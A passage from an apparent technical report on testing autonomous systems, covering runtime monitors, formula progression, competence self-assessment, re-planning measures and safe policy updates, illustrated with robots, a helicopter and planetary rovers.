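In the terminal tests, the change was in place from the start of the run. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a hidden rule partway through. An agent sees a series of cases from a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity and chooses one of four responses, from mild to strong. The rule determines which facts about a case matter and in which direction, and the agent can try out invented cases to learn it. When the rule changes, one relevant fact stops mattering, another takes its place,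 and a third starts to have the opposite effect. The agent isn't told about the change, but its results get worse.

On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53. The other five models scored 38 or less. Wang and colleagues also asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end, and kept these questions out of the agent's later context so they could not influence its behaviour. The top three models ranked in the same order at identifying what had changed. DeepSeek tried the most invented cases, averaging 113 to Gemini's 88, so the amount of exploration did not determine the ranking.

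Removing the change raised scores by only 6.2 points on average. The eight models averaged about 37 with the change, so most of their difficulty must have been in learning the rule in the first place. A tester who ran only the version with the change could easily have blamed the change for the whole shortfall.

Neither benchmark involves physical sensors. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer, using a grid world that the agent sees only partly and through noisy signals. The agent can use resources to widen its view or resolve uncertain squares. During a run, its movements may become less reliable or its sensing may require more resources. This design can show whether an agent looks again when it needs to, and how much it uses on unnecessary looks.

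### Monitors and unfinished runs

While a system is operating, its monitor receives sensor readings or events one at a time and checks them against a property, a precise statement of how the run should go. Because the run has not ended, a property that has held so far may later fail, and one that has not yet been met may still be met.

*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard solution, due to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in which the monitor's verdict can be true, false or inconclusive. For a robot's errand, these mean satisfied, violated and not yet known.

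| Property | Before anything relevant happens | What can settle it during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the restricted room | Not yet known | Violated when the robot first enters |
| Eventually obtain the signature | Not yet known | Satisfied when the manager signs |
| Obtain the signature within 60 minutes | Not yet known | Satisfied by a signature in time; violated when the time runs out |

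The monitor cannot report that the robot never enters the restricted room, no matter how long the robot stays out, because it might enter later. Similarly, a robot could wander around for a week without violating "eventually obtain the signature". For some properties, the monitor can never reach a final verdict during a run. An example is "after every refusal, eventually ask again", if the manager can always refuse again and the robot can always ask again. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect a violation.

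With a deadline, the monitor also has to keep track of the time that is left. One method, formula progression, rewrites the property after each new reading so that it describes only the rest of the run. Writing ◇[0, 60] for "at some point in the next 60 minutes", the property develops like this if nobody signs:

◇[0, 60] signed → after 20 minutes: ◇[0, 40] signed → after 59 minutes: ◇[0, 1] signed → after the deadline: false.

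If the manager signs before the deadline, the property becomes true and the monitor can stop checking it. In general, a property φ holds for the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ exactly when Progress(φ, s₀) holds for s₁, …, sₙ. The monitor can discard old readings because the rewritten property contains everything left to check.

### Monitoring an unmanned helicopter

In *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009) used formula progression on a 3.6-metre unmanned helicopter. In their main scenario, helicopters search for injured people after a tsunami and use an electromagnet to lift and deliver boxes of food and medicine.

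The monitor checks safety constraints, which must keep holding, and progress constraints, which the helicopter must satisfy in time. For example, when the helicopter picks up a box, the box must become attached within 5 seconds and then stay attached for at least 1 second. Requiring it to stay attached rules out cases in which the magnet touches the box briefly and loses it.

Doherty and colleagues chose not to have the monitor raise an alarm whenever a reading differed from the plan's prediction, because many differences are harmless. For example, a helicopter at 4.984 metres instead of 5 does not need to abort its mission. People therefore choose most of the conditions that the monitor checks. The system can derive others from the plan, such as the condition that a box stays attached from pick-up to delivery, and the designers decide which of a plan's conditions to monitor.

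Sensor readings can be missing, late or noisy. The system fills short gaps by extrapolating from earlier values. It can allow for late readings by waiting before it evaluates a given moment, but a 200-millisecond wait delays every alarm by the same amount. With noisy readings, a rule that the speed never exceeds the limit would trigger an alarm after a single bad reading. Doherty and colleagues suggest requiring instead that the measured speed always returns to the limit or below within a short time. This can be too lenient, since one low reading in each period satisfies it even if the helicopter is too fast for the rest. A stricter version requires the speed to return below the limit and stay there for a set time.

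They accept some loss of sensitivity because false alarms can be worse than missing a minor failure. A persistent false alarm may stop the helicopter from working at all, just as a continuous failure would. Their remedies cover imperfect readings from sensors that still work, but not sensors that break down completely and return nonsense.

Doherty and colleagues measured the computing load on the helicopter's own 1.4 GHz computer, with new readings every 100 milliseconds. The computer could keep up with about 2,500 properties of the form "this condition never stays false for more than a second", even with the most demanding sequence of readings. Their missions needed a few dozen at most. Longer deadlines added no load, because "within 900 milliseconds and within 800 milliseconds" simplifies to "within 800 milliseconds".

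To see whether the monitor caught failures, the researchers simulated faults such as a dropped box or a failed take-off. The simulator also produced unplanned failures, for example when a released box bounced or rolled away from its destination. On the real helicopter, they had tested only flight properties, because the winch and electromagnet were not ready, and the aircraft flew so reliably that there was little to detect. The study shows that the monitor is fast enough for the job, but its evidence about detecting failures comes mostly from simulation and does not include a rate of missed failures or false alarms.

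### Detecting that the world has left the verified model

Engineers can verify a system's decisions before release with a model checker, a program that explores every state the system can reach. They need a model of the system's surroundings, and the proof covers only surroundings that fit that model. Ferrando and colleagues generate both the model and a monitor for the running system from one description of the surroundings.

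One of their examples is a car's cruise control, which bases its decisions on four yes-or-no beliefs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without further assumptions, the model checker has to consider all 16 combinations at every step. Ferrando and colleagues added two assumptions: the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. This reduced the search from 7,378 states to 2,947, and the time from about 12 minutes to four and a half.

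Real drivers do not always behave so well. To show the risk, Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that the driver could always override it. They then had to assume that drivers never accelerate in unsafe conditions to prove that the car would eventually brake or classify itself as safe. In a simulator, a driver who broke this assumption could make the car crash, and the monitor reported the violation as soon as the driver accelerated.

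Such an alarm means that the proof no longer covers the run, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The alarm is useful only if it leaves time to respond, such as by handing control to a person or a simpler backup system.

The other example is a simulated Mars rover. The model checker ran out of memory without assumptions, but with them it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that the command to open the rover's mast always succeeds. When Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail, the monitor raised an alarm only when the rover issued its next command, a turn to the right. The assumption had no deadline, so if the rover had waited for the mast instead, the monitor would have raised no alarm during the wait.

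The monitor took an average of 0.5 milliseconds to process each event in the car example and 0.68 milliseconds in the rover example, and these times did not increase over runs of about 500 events. They do not include the wait for an event to arrive. In the mast example, nearly all of the detection delay would come from waiting for the next command.

### Estimating the system's own competence

Monitors can also help a system judge whether it is likely to succeed. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues use "proficiency self-assessment" to mean a robot's ability to judge how well it can do a particular job in particular surroundings. This assessment has to account for how fully the robot will achieve its goal, how much time it has, how much the surroundings may vary and what standard applies.

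A robot can assess itself before, during and after a task. Before leaving with a document, the office robot might estimate a 75% chance of getting the signature within an hour. It could lower this to 20% after half an hour of looking for the manager, and tell the person waiting. Afterwards, it should recognise whether it has the right signature, which will help with later estimates. In Norton and colleagues' account, a robot can also give measurements that set bounds on its proficiency, or explain why it succeeded or failed.

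Their measures include how well a robot's uncertainty matches its performance, how its predicted completion time compares with the actual time, and accuracy–rejection curves, which show how much more accurate a robot becomes as it declines the tasks it is least sure about.

For example, suppose two robots each complete 74 of the same 100 errands. Robot A gives itself a 90% chance on 60 of them and completes 54, and a 50% chance on the other 40 and completes 20. Robot B estimates 74% every time. Both sets of estimates match the results on average. But if robot A declines the errands it rates at 50%, its success rate on the errands it attempts rises from 74% to 90%. Robot B's estimates give no reason to decline one errand rather than another.

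The Brier score, common in weather forecasting, captures this difference in one number. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the estimated chance of success and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Robot A scores 0.154 and robot B 0.192.

A robot that estimates its chances of success well on familiar errands may not do so after its surroundings change. If the door numbers change and the robot still estimates a 90% chance of success, its past record is misleading. A tester can check for this by collecting estimates throughout a novelty test and scoring those made before the change separately from those made after it. A useful robot would become less confident soon after the first sign of trouble, and confident again only once it had learned the new numbers.

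Norton and colleagues add measures of how well people understand what the robot tells them. Even an accurate estimate does not help much if a supervisor hears "75%" and assumes the signature is on its way.

### What monitors miss

A monitor checks only the properties it is given. If nobody wrote one about confidential papers, the office robot could leave a contract on a café table and still satisfy "never enter the restricted room" and "obtain the signature within 60 minutes". A property can also be slightly wrong. Doherty and colleagues give the example of a rule that a box must stay attached once the helicopter is above 7 metres. If the box falls off at 5 metres on the way up, the monitor reports nothing. Their improved rule applies from the attempt to pick up the box until the helicopter deliberately releases it.

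Checking broad properties can catch some failures that nobody predicted. Doherty and colleagues describe work by Fernández and Simmons on a general monitor that detects actions that take too long. It covers any cause of delay, but the alarm may come long after the fault and gives little information about it. The monitor would also miss the contract in the café, because the robot might finish that errand early.

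Other failures go undetected because the sensors do not register them. If the robot's estimate of its position is wrong by two metres, the robot may enter the restricted room while the monitor records it as still in the corridor. The cruise-control monitor has a similar weakness because it receives what the car infers from its sensors. If the car wrongly infers that the road is clear, the monitor receives the same error and has no other information to check it against.

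In an offline test, engineers can look for these failures with an independent record, such as a ceiling camera that shows where the robot was. A simulator has such a record built in, and a system that reads it can seem more capable than it is. In Doherty and colleagues' simulated missions, the system could read the position of a dropped box directly from the simulator. On a real flight, it would have to find the box, which they had not yet tested as part of monitoring and recovery.

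## Testing re-planning after a plan becomes invalid

After a monitor detects that a box has fallen or that a manager is out of the office, the system has to decide what to do next. Re-planning means repairing the remaining plan or making a new one because the current plan no longer leads to the goal. Many surprises don't invalidate the plan, so a tester first needs a way to tell whether one has.

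### When the rest of a plan is invalid

A plan is a sequence of actions. Planning programs describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold for the action to work, and its effects, which are the changes it should make. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) gives this example of a robot that drives from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1:

{at(0)} move(0, 1) {−at(0), +at(1)}

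The robot must be at waypoint 0 before the move. Afterwards, it should no longer be there (−) and should be at waypoint 1 (+).

To check the remaining actions a₁, …, aₙ, a program starts from the current state s₀ and applies the described effects one by one. The result is a series of predicted states s₁, …, sₙ. The plan is valid if

- the preconditions of each action aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁, and
- the goal holds in sₙ.

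A plan can become invalid because a change in the world removes a condition that a later action needs, because an action no longer has the effects in its description, or because the user has changed the goal. A change does not invalidate the plan if no remaining action needs what changed and the goal does not mention it.

This check relies on the robot's own information. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, distinguished the outside world from the robot's model of it, and actions from the robot's descriptions of them. A plan can be valid in the robot's model but fail in the actual corridor. A tester should therefore check validity against the simulator or the real building, and use the robot's model only to explain the robot's choices.

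### Two interruptions to the signature errand

Suppose the office robot has a purchase form that the manager and then the vice president must sign. Its plan might look like this:

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the manager's office | Robot has the form | Robot is at the manager's office |
| 2. Get the manager's signature | Manager is there | Manager has signed |
| 3. Go to the vice president's office | Robot has the form | Robot is at the vice president's office |
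| 4. Get the vice president's signature | Vice president is there; manager has signed | Vice president has signed |
| 5. Return the form to the buyer | Both have signed | Buyer has the signed form |

The robot arrives and the manager is out, so a precondition of step 2 is not met. Step 3 would still work, but step 4 would not, because it needs the manager's signature. If the robot finds the manager elsewhere or waits, it can keep steps 3 to 5. If it goes to someone with equivalent authority, it also has to change the condition "manager has signed" in steps 4 and 5. The instruction to get the necessary signatures does not specify whether a deputy counts, how long the purchase can wait, or whether the vice president may sign first.

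NIST's 2001 white paper adds a second interruption, in which the vice president refuses to sign without more information. Every listed precondition of step 4 holds, but the step does not have its effect because its description omits the condition that the vice president must know enough about the purchase. The robot makes a new set of plans. It asks the person who requested the purchase for background, or prints the product's specifications and the alternatives that the buyer rejected. Then it returns, presents the information and offers the form again.

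The manager's signature and step 5 normally remain valid after this detour. But if the vice president's questions lead the buyer to choose a different product, the manager has signed for something the company is no longer buying. The instruction also does not specify how much information is enough, or whether the vice president may see the rejected offers.

Before a test, the tester can list which completed steps should remain valid after each interruption. A robot that asks the manager to sign the same form twice may still complete the errand, but it wastes the manager's time.

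### Repairing the old plan or starting again

A system can adapt the old plan or discard it and plan afresh from the current state. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two approaches. Stability is the similarity of the new plan to the old one. A simple measure counts the differences between an old plan π and a new plan π′:

D(π, π′) = actions in π but not in π′ + actions in π′ but not in π.

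A lower D means a more stable plan. When the manager is out, steps 2 to 5 remain. If the robot goes to a deputy instead, it removes one step (getting the manager's signature) and adds two (going to the deputy and getting the deputy's signature), so D = 3. If the vice president may sign first, the robot can keep all four steps and add one trip back to the manager, so D = 1.

But this count ignores the order of the steps. The second plan moves the manager's signature from before the vice president's to after it. A stricter count that treats a moved step as one removal and one addition gives 3 for both plans. Testers should use the stricter count if people have arranged their day around the original order.

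Fox and colleagues argue that stability is valuable in itself. For example, people may have already approved the old plan and would have to review every change. Their repair method, built on the planner LPG, produced more stable plans than planning from scratch did, and could do so more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) cites this result in its study of planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. The result is experimental, however, and in the worst case repairing a plan takes as much work as making a new one.

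A repair can also change more than it needs to. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents the first method that guarantees a plan as close as possible to the old one. Testers can use such a method to calculate the smallest possible difference, D_min, and count the unnecessary changes as D − D_min. This is fairer than using D alone, because some interruptions require large changes. For example, if the buyer cancels the purchase, the robot should drop nearly every remaining step.

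### When an action stops working as described

Re-planning does not help if the planner still uses a wrong description of an action. A robot that believes the direct route to waypoint 1 is open will keep choosing it, even after repeated failures. The 2023 paper on action descriptions addresses this problem in Gwendolen, a programming language for agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals.

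The agent keeps a log of recent actions, their outcomes and the resulting changes in its beliefs. Every action has a failure threshold. When the number of failures in the log reaches that threshold, the agent stops relying on the description. The log has a fixed length, so occasional failures over a long period do not add up.

The agent then learns a new description from the failures. It gives them weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, from oldest to newest, and adds up the weights of identical outcomes. Suppose the robot ended up at waypoint 3 in the two oldest failures and did not move in the two newest. Then "at waypoint 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "no movement" scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the agent concludes that the action now has no effect.

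If all four failures had ended at waypoint 3, the agent would have learned that move(0, 1) leads there. A planner then looks for a sequence of actions that has the failed action's original effect. Here it would find move(0, 1) followed by move(3, 1), and the agent would insert this patch wherever its plans use the old action.

The researchers tested the program on a simulated patrol of five waypoints, numbered 0 to 4. The robot's plan was to visit them in order, but move(0, 1) now took it to waypoint 2. The four moves in the original plan were always available, and each of the remaining moves was available with probability p. The table shows how many of ten runs produced a patch, next to the number a perfect planner would average.

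| p | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Perfect planner | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The second row follows from the map. The robot can always reach waypoints 2, 3 and 4, so a patch exists exactly when at least one of them has a direct route to waypoint 1. If the routes are independent, the probability that a patch exists is 1 − (1 − p)³. A perfect planner would average about 80 patches in 100 runs, and the program found 83. The success rates therefore mostly reflect how often a patch existed. To measure the program itself, a tester would have to separate the maps that have a patch from those that don't.

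*Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* acknowledges a weakness in the learning method, which treats all the changes after an action as a single outcome. If the robot notices a second robot on some arrivals but not others, the method counts otherwise identical arrivals as different outcomes and splits the weight between them. Sensor noise, which the simulation left out, would make this more common.

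### Checking new plans and goals with a model checker

A new plan may reach the goal and still be dangerous. In *GRAVITAS*, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) use a model checker both to find plans and to rule out unsafe ones. They designed their system for an underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed and has little contact with its operators.

The model checker plans by searching for a reachable state in which the vehicle has surveyed the required positions and is at its pick-up point. If it finds one, the sequence of actions that leads there is the plan. Each goal has a reward and energy use has a penalty, so the model checker can choose the plan with the highest total.

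This calculation includes the operators' priorities. Bride and colleagues make the reward for reaching the pick-up point far larger than all the survey rewards combined, so a vehicle short of energy will skip survey positions to return. Operators can also mark positions as critical, and the planner must then include them.

The same method can detect goals that conflict. After a survey, the vehicle must report its results. If no friendly ship is nearby, it must surface and use a satellite, but it must not surface near a hostile ship. When a hostile ship is nearby and no friendly ship is, the model checker finds no plan that satisfies both goals. Once the engineers add an action that moves the vehicle away from the hostile ship, the model checker finds a plan. With a longer list of goals, a search that repeatedly splits the list can identify a minimal group that the vehicle cannot achieve together.

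Bride and colleagues also verified that their model never produces a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery or surfaces within 3 units of a hostile vessel. Every new plan comes from the same model, so these guarantees still hold after re-planning. They cover only the high-level plan, not the separate program that turns it into a path and steering commands.

In a simulated mission, the vehicle had 60,000 units of energy and three areas to survey. A strong current could occur at random and temporarily double its energy use. The first area should have taken 14,400 units but took 23,284, so the system multiplied its later estimates by 1.62. It calculated that it could not survey both remaining areas and kept the one with the higher reward.

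The current then returned to normal, and the second area took 17,411 units, less than the revised estimate of 27,216. Some of the saving came from another change of plan. The system found that it had already covered the whole area, so it skipped the last pass. The old plan was still valid but would have wasted energy. Each round of planning took about one second. The vehicle reached the pick-up point.

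This single run shows that the parts work together, but not that the vehicle's decisions were good. It may have given up the third area because of a current that had already passed. A tester could check this by replaying the same conditions with a planner that is given the current in advance, and comparing the total rewards. The battery proof is also limited because it relies on modelled energy use. The vehicle re-planned only at the end of each area, so a worse current could have drained the battery halfway through one.

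Planning time grows quickly with the size of the mission. Bride and colleagues measured it on the kind of chip the vehicle carries. Choosing the order of five areas took 0.16 seconds. Choosing the entry and exit points as well took 3.2 seconds for three areas, 40 seconds for four and 291 seconds for five. The vehicle would travel about 436 metres in 291 seconds at its cruising speed of 5.4 km/h.

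One proposal for larger missions is to have a faster, unverified planner produce a plan and have the model checker test only that plan. If the plan fails, the planner produces another. The accepted plan has the same safety guarantees but may not be the best available. The planner could also be a language model, since the guarantees do not depend on how the plan was produced.

### Test environments that force a change of plan

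*Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation* (Graebener, 2024) ties interruptions to the robot's progress rather than to fixed times, because a slow robot and a fast one would be at different steps of the plan at the same moment. The robot knows its own goal but not the tester's additional objective. An optimization program chooses which movements to block at each stage, so that any run that reaches the robot's goal also meets the tester's objective. The program leaves as many routes open as it can, including some that lead to failure, because a robot with only one option has no chance to make a mistake.

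In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to rescue a beaver from a hallway and bring it back to a laboratory with two doors. The tester wanted to see the robot use both doors. In the simulation, the robot left through the first door and tried to return the same way, but that door had locked behind it as part of the test. The robot had to change its plan and use the second door. Graebener also ran the experiment with a real robot.

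These test environments always leave the robot a route to its goal. This makes failures easier to interpret, since a correct robot could have passed. It also means the tests never show what the robot would do if both doors were locked.

Some runs may contain no interruption. In another experiment, a second robot blocked the direct route until the first one went to refuel. If the first robot had refueled early, the second would not have blocked it. Testers therefore need to record whether each run required a change of plan. Otherwise, a robot that happens to avoid the interruption will appear to be good at re-planning.

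### A protocol for testing re-planning

On the signature errand, the tester would first write a full description of the goal, including conditions the robot is not told. The tester would then record the original plan in an undisturbed run and interrupt further runs at chosen steps, such as before the manager signs, between the two signatures and after both. Interrupting the errand at a later step leaves more finished work for the robot to preserve.

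The interruptions should include

- a harmless change, such as a closed corridor that the robot does not need
- a change with a valid alternative, such as a manager who has moved to another room
- a change whose easiest solution breaks a rule, such as an absent manager and a colleague next door who has no authority to sign
- a change with no valid alternative, such as a manager who is away until after the deadline when nobody else may sign.

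| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the first available sign of the change until the system revises its plan or stops; share of harmless changes that cause needless re-planning |
| Success | Share of solvable cases in which the system reaches the goal; share of unsolvable cases in which it stops and reports the problem |
| Extra cost | (Cost of the new plan − cost of the best valid plan) ÷ cost of the best valid plan |
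| Unnecessary changes | D − D_min |
| Constraints kept | Share of runs that violate none of the tester's conditions |

When scoring the robot's new plan, testers should count the time spent planning and any finished work that the robot has to repeat. They should compare the score with that of the best valid plan based only on information available to the robot at the time. A second comparison, with a planner that has complete information, can show how much the missing information worsened the score.

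Including cases with no valid alternative can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 30 solvable cases and 10 unsolvable ones, where the correct response to an unsolvable case is to stop. Robot A returns a validly signed form in 27 of the solvable cases, but it also returns an invalidly signed one in 8 of the unsolvable cases and stops in the other 2. Robot B returns valid forms in 24 solvable cases and an invalid one in 1 unsolvable case, and stops in the other 9. Robot A wins by 35 to 25 if the tester counts signed forms, but loses by 29 to 33 on correct responses.

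This protocol needs some adjustments for agents built on language models, because they may not have a written plan. The tester can instead compare their actions in interrupted and undisturbed runs. These agents also vary from run to run, so the tester has to measure how much two undisturbed runs differ. Only a larger difference between the interrupted and undisturbed runs is evidence that the interruption caused the changes.

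The 2026 benchmarks for such agents cover parts of the protocol, but neither invalidated a long plan partway through. In their terminal tests, Singh and colleagues made the change before the agent began, and Wang and colleagues had agents respond to one case at a time. In a fuller test, the tester would withdraw a tool after the agent had finished several steps of a task. If the agent had already converted half of a set of files, for example, the tester could see whether it kept the converted files or started again.

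### When the new plan drops an unstated condition

The patrol example shows that a plan can do well on cost and stability and still be wrong. The robot's mission was to visit each waypoint in turn, but the program's written goal was only at(4), which means being at waypoint 4. In one run, the only extra route led from waypoint 3 to waypoint 1. The table compares the program's patch with the plan a planner would find if it started from scratch with the written goal. D counts repeated actions separately.

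| Plan | Route | Moves | D | Visits waypoint 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the change | 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Patched | 0 → 2 → 3 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Fresh | 0 → 2 → 3 → 4 | 3 | 1 | No |

The fresh plan is half as long as the patched one and closer to the original. It reaches the written goal, and every action in it works as described. But it skips a waypoint the robot was supposed to inspect. The original plan included that waypoint because a programmer knew the purpose of the patrol, but nobody wrote the requirement into the goal.

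The patch kept the visit to waypoint 1 because the program tries to reproduce every effect of the failed action, whether or not the goal requires it. The researchers suggest working out which effects are necessary, so that the program can repair more plans. This improvement could remove the visit when at(4) is the only stated goal.

A patch that reproduces the old effects can cause a different problem if it also has extra effects. Suppose the new route takes the robot through a puddle, and the next step requires dry wheels. The patch gets the robot to the right place but makes the next step impossible. Checking the validity of the whole plan would reveal this problem, because dry wheels are a stated precondition, but it would not reveal the missed waypoint.

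The signature errand can go wrong in the same way. In the original plan, the robot carries the form from one signatory to the next, so nobody else sees the prices, although the plan contains no rule about confidentiality. When the vice president asks for more information, the robot prints the rejected offers on a shared printer and collects them ten minutes later. It gets the signature, but anyone who passed the printer could have read the offers.

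A system could look for such losses by comparing the predicted results of the two plans. For the patrol, the comparison would show that the new plan no longer visits waypoint 1, but it might also show that the robot no longer passes the coffee machine or arrives before noon. A user who receives twenty such differences may miss the important one. Bride and colleagues avoid some of this work by having operators set rewards and mark critical positions before the mission, but that protects only what the operators thought of.

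Testers can check this ability by pairing one instruction with two hidden requirements, as in the example of stopping half a metre or two metres from the window, and interrupting both runs in the same way. In one run the user needs every waypoint inspected, and in the other the user needs the robot at waypoint 4 as soon as possible. The robot can pass both reliably only if it finds out what the user wants, by asking or by consulting something like an inspection schedule. If it can do neither, it can still report that it skipped waypoint 1, so that the user can send it back.

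## Verifying learned behaviour before deployment

Re-planning changes how a robot carries out one errand, while learning also changes how it will carry out later ones. After a month of collecting signatures, the office robot might start its rounds earlier, take other corridors or approach people it used to avoid. Some of these changes may be improvements, but if engineers verified the robot only before that month, their results would not cover its new decision rule.

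A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation the system can recognise. A proof or test result applies to one policy, and an update may change the action in a handful of situations or in thousands. These changes are hard to predict. Developers of Soar, a software architecture for intelligent agents, told the computer scientist Diana Gordon that adding even a simple learning mechanism can make a system much less predictable.

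Engineers can switch learning off before release so that their verification still applies to the policy, but the system then cannot adapt to anything its designers did not foresee. If they leave learning on, they can allow only changes that preserve a verified property, use records from running the old policy to decide whether to approve each new one, or block forbidden actions as the system attempts them.

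### Learning steps that cannot break a rule

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011; first published in 2000) studies agents whose plans are finite-state automata. Such a plan has a limited number of states, a list of the actions the agent may take in each, and rules for moving between them. Before release, a model checker verifies the plan against the written properties. After release, the agent changes its plan in small steps and re-verifies it after each one, unless that kind of step has been proven harmless. If the check fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan.

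The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human. Gordon considers the law too general to implement and replaces it with properties that a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file."

Her main example is a planetary mission. A far rover collects samples and passes them to an intermediate rover, which delivers them to a lander that transmits data to Earth. The team has to satisfy two properties:

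- the intermediate rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting
- whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something.

Gordon's model checker confirmed both for the team's original plan. Suppose the lander's transmitter then breaks, and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. This step is safe without another check. A plan S allows a certain set of action sequences, L(S), and deleting an action can remove sequences from that set but never add any:

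L(S′) ⊆ L(S),

where S′ is the plan after the deletion. If every sequence satisfied both properties before, all the remaining ones still do. It may seem that a deletion could cut the route from the far rover's delivery to the lander's receipt. But if the new plan allowed a delivery with no later receipt, the old plan would have allowed it too.

Adding an action is unsafe. When the lander is ready to receive, its plan allows only receiving. Suppose it also learns to transmit from that state so that data reaches Earth sooner. If the intermediate rover has just entered its delivering state, where it can only deliver, the lander could transmit during a delivery, which the first property forbids.

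The table shows which steps Gordon proves safe when the agent or team uses a single plan.

| Learning step | "Never do X" | "After X, eventually do Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an action, or narrow the conditions for a transition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Stay in the current state where the old plan moved on | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
| Add an action or a transition | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

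If each agent has its own plan and learns separately, only the deletions and narrowings remain safe. For example, if the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state instead of moving on to receiving, this adds no new action to its plan. But the team can now reach a situation where the intermediate rover has to deliver while the lander may still be transmitting.

These proofs cover only the properties that someone wrote down. A lander that never transmits again satisfies both properties, and so does a team that never collects a sample. Gordon notes that the learner must also check that it has not produced a useless plan, meaning one that allows no action sequences. A plan can pass that check and still fail to serve the mission. Similarly, an agent can obey the rule against deleting files and still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them with blanks.

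### Re-checking only what changed

Agents often learn in order to gain new abilities, so a rule that allowed only deletions would be very restrictive. For other changes, Gordon's incremental method speeds up re-verification by starting the search in the states that the change affected and first following only the changed action.

She tested it on teams of three agents with 45 states each, which gives 45³ = 91,125 combined states. For "never" properties, a full check took an average of 0.212 seconds and the incremental check took 0.0005 seconds, about 400 times faster. For "eventually" properties, rebuilding and checking the combined plan took 0.771 seconds in full and 0.093 seconds incrementally, about eight times faster.

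The largest time saving came from a test for a single kind of step, in which the agent allows one more action on an existing transition. The test looks only at that transition. It rejects the new action if that action could create an obligation to respond, or if the old actions on the transition count as a required response and the new one does not. The test took 0.000006 seconds, compared with 2,871 seconds (48 minutes) for a full check, making it nearly half a billion times faster.

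That comparison overstates the quick test's speed advantage, because the full check listed every violation, an average of more than 12,500 per run, while the quick test gave a single verdict. In the experiment where the changes happened to cause no violations, a full check of equally large plans took 0.18 seconds. For harmless changes, the quick test may therefore be closer to 30,000 times faster.

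The quick test never approves a harmful change, but it rejects many harmless ones. It rejected 73% of the changes to the 45-state plans. Needless rejections made up half of its results on those plans and a third on the 25-state plans. Gordon replies that an agent can try many alternatives in the time a full check would take. This works if an acceptable alternative exists and the agent can find it.

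Her method also requires a plan with an explicit list of states and transitions. A neural network has no such list, and one round of training may change most of its parameters at once. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between symbolic methods, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and machine learning, which usually scales better to large problems. When nobody can inspect a learned policy as a list of states and transitions, engineers need evidence from its behaviour.

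### Approving a new policy from the old policy's records

The most direct way to evaluate a new policy is to use it, but that exposes people to its mistakes. Off-policy evaluation instead uses a log of what the old policy did to estimate how well the new one would perform.

Suppose the office robot chooses between visiting the manager in the morning (A) and in the afternoon (B). The old policy chooses A half the time, and the new one would choose it 80% of the time. The manager signs only in the morning, so A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. If the robot averaged the rewards in its log, it would get 0.5, the value of the old policy.

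Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the policies. It gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often, and less weight to the others. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, a 2020 paper on systems that make one choice at a time, gives the estimate as

estimate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ.

Here n is the number of logged choices, rᵢ is the result of choice i, pᵢ is the probability with which the old policy made it, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would do the same in situation xᵢ. In the example, A has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If half of the logged visits were in the morning, the estimate is

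0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8,

which is correct, because the new policy would get a signature on 80% of its visits.

An estimate of a policy's performance from a short log can be high by luck. Testers therefore calculate a lower confidence bound, a value that the true performance exceeds with a chosen level of confidence. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh describe a method that lets the user choose a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The probability that the method returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ. If the user sets the minimum to the current policy's performance, they deploy a new policy only if its lower bound is above that minimum.

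One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

lower bound = estimate − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where b is the largest possible weighted result, here 1.6. Another comes from Student's t-test. The table uses δ = 0.05 and assumes that half of the logged visits were in the morning.

| Logged visits | Estimate | Hoeffding bound | t-test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
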